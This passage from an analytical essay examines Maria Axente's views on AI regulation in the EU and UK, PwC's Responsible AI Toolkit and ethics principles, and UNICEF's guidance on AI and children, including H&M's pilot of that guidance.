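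But the amendments reduced what providers must make public. Under the 2024 Act, a provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only spots duplicate job applications. The provider must then record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments removed the summary of those reasons from the database entry. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but job applicants and journalists lose an easy way to question it. This looks like a mistake, given New York's experience with employers that exempted themselves.

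The provisions on voluntary codes of conduct changed less between the draft and the adopted Act. Mökander and colleagues welcomed the draft's support for these codes but called it a missed opportunity that the draft did not specify how to assess adherence. Under Article 95 of the adopted Act, codes should have clear objectives and indicators of progress. An auditor could use these to assess adherence, but companies are not required to hire one.

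The amendments could make bias easier to measure because they allow more companies to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lack of such data undermined many of the New York audits. But the amendments don't offer the guidance on competing definitions of fairness that Mökander and colleagues had requested.

### The UK's reliance on existing regulators

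In its March 2023 white paper, the UK government decided against a general AI law and asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Ashurst's *United Kingdom* (2025) names the main regulators as those for competition, data protection, communications and finance. For the credit-scoring program, the Financial Conduct Authority would look at how lenders treat customers, and the Information Commissioner's Office would look at how they use personal data.

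The principles are not binding in themselves. The UK government kept them that way in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the white paper consultation, and asked regulators to publish their plans for applying them.

The UK government has tried to build a market for AI assurance without making audits compulsory. In a 2021 roadmap, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation hoped for a thriving assurance industry within five years. It wanted customers to demand evidence about AI systems and standards bodies to agree on what to measure.

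In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a second roadmap, on third-party assurance, which focused on the quality of outside auditors. The department planned to form a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession, and announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. These measures could help a bank recognise a competent auditor but don't require it to use one.

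Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By March 2025, Ashurst judged that the mood favoured light-touch legislation. That October, in *AI can be a growth driver*, Hersey (2025) described a government pursuing small pro-innovation changes and asked whether it would need a fuller AI law to avert a public backlash. Ministers had not introduced one by then. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had proposed a private bill to create an AI authority and require companies to admit auditors it had accredited. This was close to what Mökander and Axente recommended, but the bill lacked government support.

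Axente's own opinion of these policies is hard to establish. IAPP lists a 2025 talk by her on the Bletchley Declaration, the 2023 agreement in which governments promised to cooperate on the risks of advanced AI, but the listing gives only the title. She held posts at techUK and with the parliamentary group, but their statements may not reflect her views. The same is true of a PwC briefing on the white paper that names her as a contact.

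Her 2021 auditing paper is a better guide, although it predates the white paper. Its suggestion to give existing regulators more powers fits the UK's approach, but the 2025 roadmap did not create the oversight body the paper called for.

Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), including Floridi, Axente's co-author on the AI Act paper, criticised the white paper in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*. They accepted that existing regulators could develop rules suited to their sectors, but warned that central government increasingly wanted to promote innovation by weakening checks, which would undermine the regulators' work.

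Katherine Holden of techUK defended the government's approach as proportionate in evidence to a House of Lords committee. She argued that sector regulators should make decisions because they understand their own fields. The committee also heard that a central team could help regulators understand large language models.

Holden's reply works well for lending, where the Financial Conduct Authority knows the market and has legal powers. It is less convincing for recruitment, which has no regulator of its own. The Information Commissioner's Office covers applicants' data and the Equality and Human Rights Commission covers discrimination, but neither has to approve hiring software before an employer uses it. Expertise also doesn't answer the worry of Roberts and colleagues, since a regulator can understand its sector well and still come under pressure from ministers to be lenient.

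## How does she say businesses should put AI ethics into practice and protect children?

Laws leave many decisions about AI to the companies that build or buy it. Axente's advice on those decisions appears in PwC's Responsible AI Toolkit and in her articles, interviews and talks. Most of it is about how companies can turn principles such as fairness into everyday work that someone is responsible for. She has also advised UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, which publishes guidance for governments and companies on protecting children's rights when using AI.

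### PwC's Responsible AI Toolkit

PwC describes the toolkit as a set of frameworks, tools and processes that it adapts to each client. It had close to 30 items by late 2021, when Axente explained them in the Data Democratization Podcast episode *Responsible AI by design with Maria Axente, PwC UK*. She compared them to Lego bricks because a client can start with the problem that matters most to it and add other pieces later.

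Some of the items are software for testing a model's fairness, explainability, robustness, security and handling of personal data. The rest help a client organise itself, and include an ethics framework, a list of AI risks with matching controls, and trackers of national AI strategies and regulation. PwC's team added a procurement framework after realising that clients buy most of their AI from other companies.

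PwC works with a client in four stages. Its staff assess existing models and processes for gaps, build new ones, validate and deploy them, and then check the controls and train internal auditors. A retailer that had bought software to sort job applications might begin with the procurement framework and ask the vendor what data it had used. The retailer could then put a manager in charge of the software and test its results.

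Clients were less interested in the software tests than in the other items. Axente explained that testing for fairness is a kind of audit, and most companies weren't ready for one because their processes and responsibilities were still unclear. This fits her view, in the paper she wrote with Mökander that year, that an auditor should examine the organisation as well as the code. But a company with unclear responsibilities may have the greatest need to test its model, and it can compare the results for men and women before it settles who is responsible for what.

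Axente credits "a global team" with the toolkit. Fiddler AI's *Responsible AI Podcast Ep.1*, a write-up of another interview, says her team created the first responsible AI framework in 2017. PwC's UK page lists her as one of four contacts and does not name an author.

### Nine principles, then ten

Golbin and Axente (2021) published *9 ethical AI principles for organizations to follow* in June of that year to make sense of the many ethics guidelines then in circulation. Ilana Golbin led responsible AI work at PwC in the United States. The team had collected more than 90 sets of guidelines containing over 200 principles, recorded who had published each one, and merged the principles into nine.

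All kinds of organisation prioritised fairness. Safety came up more often in industries that work with physical equipment. Few organisations treated obeying the law as an ethical principle, and it appeared mostly in documents from government agencies and industry associations.

Two months later, Axente and Golbin (2021) listed ten principles in *Ethical AI*: interpretability, reliability and robustness, security, accountability, beneficiality (regard for the common good), privacy, human agency (people's ability to oversee a system and step in), lawfulness, fairness and safety. The first two help a company find out what its system is doing, and the other eight guide what the company should do about it. In June, the authors had called these two groups "epistemic" and "general" principles.

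They don't explain why nine became ten, or what rules they used to merge 200 principles into so few. Another team might have put security under safety, or split privacy in two. The list usefully summarises what organisations were promising in 2021, but the agreement it describes comes partly from the merging, since two organisations can both promise fairness and mean different things by it.

Golbin and Axente knew this, and the steps that follow the list are the more useful part of their method. They say a company should first put each principle in context by finding out whom the system affects, what those people value and where their interests conflict. The company should then tie the principle to a specific human right and to its own stated values, so that anyone can later trace a design decision back to its reasons, which they call traceability.

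Their example is fairness in hiring. In the United States, developers can check their software against the federal employment regulator's four-fifths rule, familiar from the New York audits. Suppose a retailer's software shortlists 50 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women for warehouse jobs. The rates are 25% and 18%, so the women's rate is 72% of the men's, below four-fifths. The retailer could have an analyst run this comparison every month and, whenever the figure drops below 80%, stop using the software's rankings until a named manager has found out why.

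The same retailer couldn't use that check unchanged in its British shops. The Equality Act 2010 protects people against direct and indirect discrimination but doesn't set a ratio, so the British team would have to choose a threshold and write down its reasons. Traceability would help a colleague or a court follow those reasons, but it wouldn't show that they were good, since a company could trace two conflicting definitions of fairness back to the same human right.

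### Ethics as the vision, responsible AI as the work

In the 2021 podcast, Axente distinguished AI ethics from responsible AI. In AI ethics, she said, philosophers and social scientists help explore what a good life with AI would look like. She said responsible AI puts that vision into practice through rules, risk management and changes in how people behave. In the Fiddler AI interview, which probably dates from earlier in 2021, she complained that most definitions of responsible AI only describe the desired result. She wanted to define it by the processes that lead to that result.

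Van Rijmenam says Axente worked at the level of the organisation, the product or team, and the individual (*Between Two Bots with Maria Axente, Responsible AI Lead at PwC UK*, podcast page, about autumn 2021).

She advised organisations to budget for responsible AI as a major change and not to leave it to a few enthusiasts. She also advised them to use what they already have. A company with an ethics committee, for example, can teach the committee's members enough about AI to judge a proposed system, which is easier than starting a second committee.

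She recommended that teams use impact assessments, which are questionnaires about who a system will affect and how. Data scientists had told her they were willing to consider ethics but wanted a list of questions. Yet in the Fiddler AI interview she warned teams against "giant impact assessments and questionnaires" and preferred a few simple additions to the way they already work. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the questionnaire is short, but a short one can miss things, and she doesn't say how a team should decide what to leave out.

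She compared individual data scientists to doctors, because the numbers on their screens are "people's lives". She said doctors don't carry the responsibility alone, because hospitals and professional rules support them, and data scientists need similar support. For teams that do the work well, she suggested rewards such as bonuses, time off, volunteering for charities and a trip to Disneyland.

She said responsible AI might give a company an advantage over its competitors, but that there was little hard data yet, and she called it "a bit of a leap of faith". She thought any advantage should be temporary, because she hoped every company would eventually work this way.

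### Trustworthiness before trust

By 2024 Axente was talking more about trust. At the business software conference that ERP Today covered, she described trust as a belief that someone will behave ethically and reliably over time. Trustworthiness consists of qualities others can check, such as consistency, transparency and accountability. She told companies to establish trustworthiness first and compared the task to aviation, where passengers rely on a system of safety checks.

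This distinction is helpful because a chatbot that writes fluently may win people's trust while giving them wrong answers. A company that measured only customer confidence would count it as a success. But some of the qualities she names are much easier to measure than others. A team can run the same loan application through its software 100 times and count how often the answer changes. Accountability is harder to measure, although an auditor can at least check whether a named person has the power to switch the software off.

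She proposed three layers of work. The first is technical tools for testing, validation and monitoring. The second is institutional processes that give people clear responsibilities. These start with an inventory, since many organisations don't know which AI systems they are using. The third is engagement with stakeholders, including social scientists, policymakers and the people who will use the system. She mentioned citizens' juries, in which members of the public discuss uses of AI such as recruitment and medical diagnosis.

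Her earlier framework, in the Fiddler AI interview, also had three layers: ethics and regulation, governance and risk, and performance. The biggest change in 2024 was probably that she added a separate layer for outsiders, which follows from her view that engineers should not have to choose a definition of fairness by themselves.

### Generative and multimodal AI at work

In an undated European Business Magazine interview, Axente discussed how generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, lets almost any employee use AI without asking the IT department. The interview is probably from about 2025, because she seems to refer to her new company, Responsible Intelligence. The agency that books her talks conducted it and did not press her on details.

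She said policies can end up "buried in a handbook", so companies need training and psychological safety, meaning staff can question an AI system without fear of punishment. She also wants staff to have the choice not to use AI. In her workshops, people from departments such as procurement and marketing work through realistic dilemmas and decide what responsible behaviour would be in each case.

The choice not to use AI is the hardest part of this advice to follow. A recruiter who refuses to use screening software that handles 500 applications an hour has a real choice only if her employer gives her another way to do the job and adjusts her targets. Axente doesn't explain how companies should manage this, or whether it would apply to jobs that employers have redesigned around AI.

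She said leaders should use AI in marketing to deepen authenticity because only people can create meaning. This guidance is rather vague and leaves marketing teams to decide whether to label a synthetic photograph and who checks it before publication.

Multimodal systems, the subject of her September 2025 keynote, raise harder problems, although the abstract that the UK Open Multimodal AI Network published doesn't include them. One likely difficulty is that a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can be insulting when a system combines them, so testing its images and text separately would miss the insult.

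She still wants companies to manage risk in proportion and to involve people from across the business. In 2021 she spoke mainly about data scientists and buyers, but she now pays more attention to the employees who use the finished product. Her older methods also need additions, because a selection rate only makes sense when a system accepts or rejects people. It can't be used to test a generated advertisement, for example, and neither the interview nor the abstract includes a test to replace it.

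### What companies report

PwC (2025) surveyed 310 US business leaders in September and October 2025, and 58% chose better returns on AI investment and greater efficiency as a benefit of responsible AI. PwC presents this as evidence that companies are "realizing measurable returns". However, PwC asked what respondents thought organisations "can gain", so someone whose company had gained nothing could still choose that answer. PwC also sells responsible AI services. The figure shows that executives view responsible AI favourably, but it isn't reliable evidence about profits.

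The answers about difficulties are more believable, since PwC has less reason to want them. Half the respondents said a main barrier was turning principles into processes that work at scale, although PwC still benefits from this finding because it sells help with that task. About 61% said responsible AI was already part of their company's core operations and decisions. The other 39% were still training staff or writing basic policies. In her Fiddler AI interview, Axente had hoped that responsible AI would be the only way of doing AI within five years.

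PwC also found that 56% of executives said technical teams, such as IT, engineering and data, now lead this work. The firm welcomes the change because these teams make the design decisions, but this is in some tension with Axente's advice that the organisation should set the ethical boundaries. PwC proposes that other staff review the technical teams' work and that auditors check both groups. This would address her concern if the reviewers can overrule the engineers.

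There is less evidence from outside the consulting industry. In July 2026, UNICEF brought together 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses, to discuss children's rights in AI governance. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) reports that many accepted the principles but struggled to apply them. They described overworked product managers and engineers focused on making things work, and they asked for checklists, case studies and clearer standards. Some said companies had too little incentive to test products for child safety before release, because tests take time and can create legal risks.

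The participants were a small group who had chosen to attend, and UNICEF wants companies to adopt its guidance. Still, the participants described the same obstacle as PwC's respondents, which suggests that Axente identified the right problem in 2021 and that toolkits, including hers, had not solved it for many companies five years later.

### Children who did not choose the algorithm

In her European Business Magazine interview, Axente argued that AI is shaping children's learning, relationships and sense of self, although they "didn't choose the algorithm or the platform" and cannot control it. Adults are therefore setting norms for people who had no say in them. She said that if adults get this wrong, the next generation will suffer the consequences.

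The point about control is strong. A 10-year-old cannot change how a video app picks the next clip, and may not know that it is picking one. The point about choice is weaker for chatbots, which many children seek out, although they have no part in deciding how the chatbots answer. UNICEF's *AI for children* reports that more than a third of 9- to 11-year-olds in Argentina turn to ChatGPT for information. UNICEF (2026) estimates that at least 20 million children in 10 countries have used AI, and that one in ten ask it about things that worry them.

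Her claims about identity and self-worth go further than the research does. UNICEF itself says evidence is lacking on how AI affects children's social, emotional and cognitive development. Without that evidence, companies have reason to test carefully before release, but it is too early to speak as if the harm were known.

UNICEF lists Axente in both of its expert advisory groups on AI and children, first for PwC and now for techUK. The only other person in both is Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. UNICEF itself is responsible for the guidance.

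### What UNICEF asks of companies

UNICEF based its guidance on AI and children on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. It published a draft in September 2020, a second version in 2021 and a third in 2025. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* lists the third version's ten requirements. The table pairs them with related recommendations from the 2021 version, as summarised in UNICEF Switzerland and Liechtenstein's *Policy guidance on AI for children*.

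| Requirement in 2025 | A related recommendation from 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. Regulation, oversight and compliance | Set up oversight bodies and ways to seek redress |
| 2. Safety | Test systems and keep monitoring their effects on children |
| 3. Data and privacy | Build in privacy from the design stage |
| 4. Non-discrimination and fairness | Include data about many different children |
| 5. Transparency, explainability and accountability | Describe AI in words that suit the child's age |
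| 6. Respect for rights through responsible AI practice | Teach managers and developers about children's rights |
| 7. Best interests, development and well-being | Design systems around children's rights |
| 8. Inclusion | Let children take part in design and policy |
| 9. Preparing children for AI | Work with schools and other educators |
| 10. An enabling environment | Support research on AI with children |

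The clearest structural change is that UNICEF now lists regulation and oversight as the first requirement, whereas in 2021 it placed them under transparency. Children's development moved from first to seventh, although UNICEF does not call the order a ranking. The new version also covers AI companions, AI-generated sexual abuse images, child labour in the AI supply chain, environmental damage and armed conflict.

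UNICEF applies its guidance to any system that affects children, even if the product is meant for adults. The introduction to its 2025 guidance also addresses businesses that buy AI from others. For example, if a shop installs a chatbot and teenagers start confiding in it, the shop should consider their privacy and safety even though another company built the chatbot.

UNICEF has since published more practical material. *Child Rights and Responsible Technology* describes a toolbox, with a spreadsheet and step-by-step instructions, for assessing how a digital product affects children's rights. *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), which covers chatbots and companions, comes with separate recommendations for business. These are voluntary, like the ethics-based audits that Axente and Mökander proposed.

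### What happened when organisations tried it

UNICEF invited governments and companies to try the early guidance and published eight case studies. UNICEF's *Pilot testing 'Policy Guidance on AI for Children'* includes a Finnish service for children who have experienced online harassment, a mental health chatbot at a Helsinki hospital, and Haru, a prototype companion robot. Haru's researchers asked schoolchildren in Japan and Uganda what they understood by fairness.

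The fashion retailer H&M is the most useful case for an ordinary business because it had no AI products aimed at children. According to UNICEF's *H&M Group case study*, the company already expected every AI team to review its product against a 30-question checklist with responsible AI staff, agree on fixes and repeat the review after release. During the pilot, H&M set up a working group to imagine how children might come into contact with its systems. It then added a question to ask teams to consider the effects on children and protect their rights.

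H&M also ran an Ethical AI Debate Club, which closely resembles Axente's workshops. In one session, staff had to argue for or against keeping an imaginary voice assistant called Mauricio. Customers, many of them teenagers, had begun to confide in it about their romances and personal habits, and this information would help H&M sell clothes.

The case study describes a sensible process, but much of it consists of plans, and H&M staff helped UNICEF prepare it. It doesn't report any product that H&M changed or withdrew because of the new question, or compare teams that used the checklist with teams that didn't. A company could check whether the question works by counting how often it leads to a design change.

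Early critics doubted that the guidance was specific enough, and Leiden Law Blog's *Growing up with AI* called it "still far away from providing practical guidance to stakeholders". UNICEF's later tools address part of this criticism, but participants at the 2026 workshop raised problems that a checklist can't solve. Parents and children share devices, so stronger protection for a child may make a product worse for an adult. Checking users' ages can mean collecting more personal data from everyone. Companies that wanted to consult children, as UNICEF recommends, were unsure how to do so safely.
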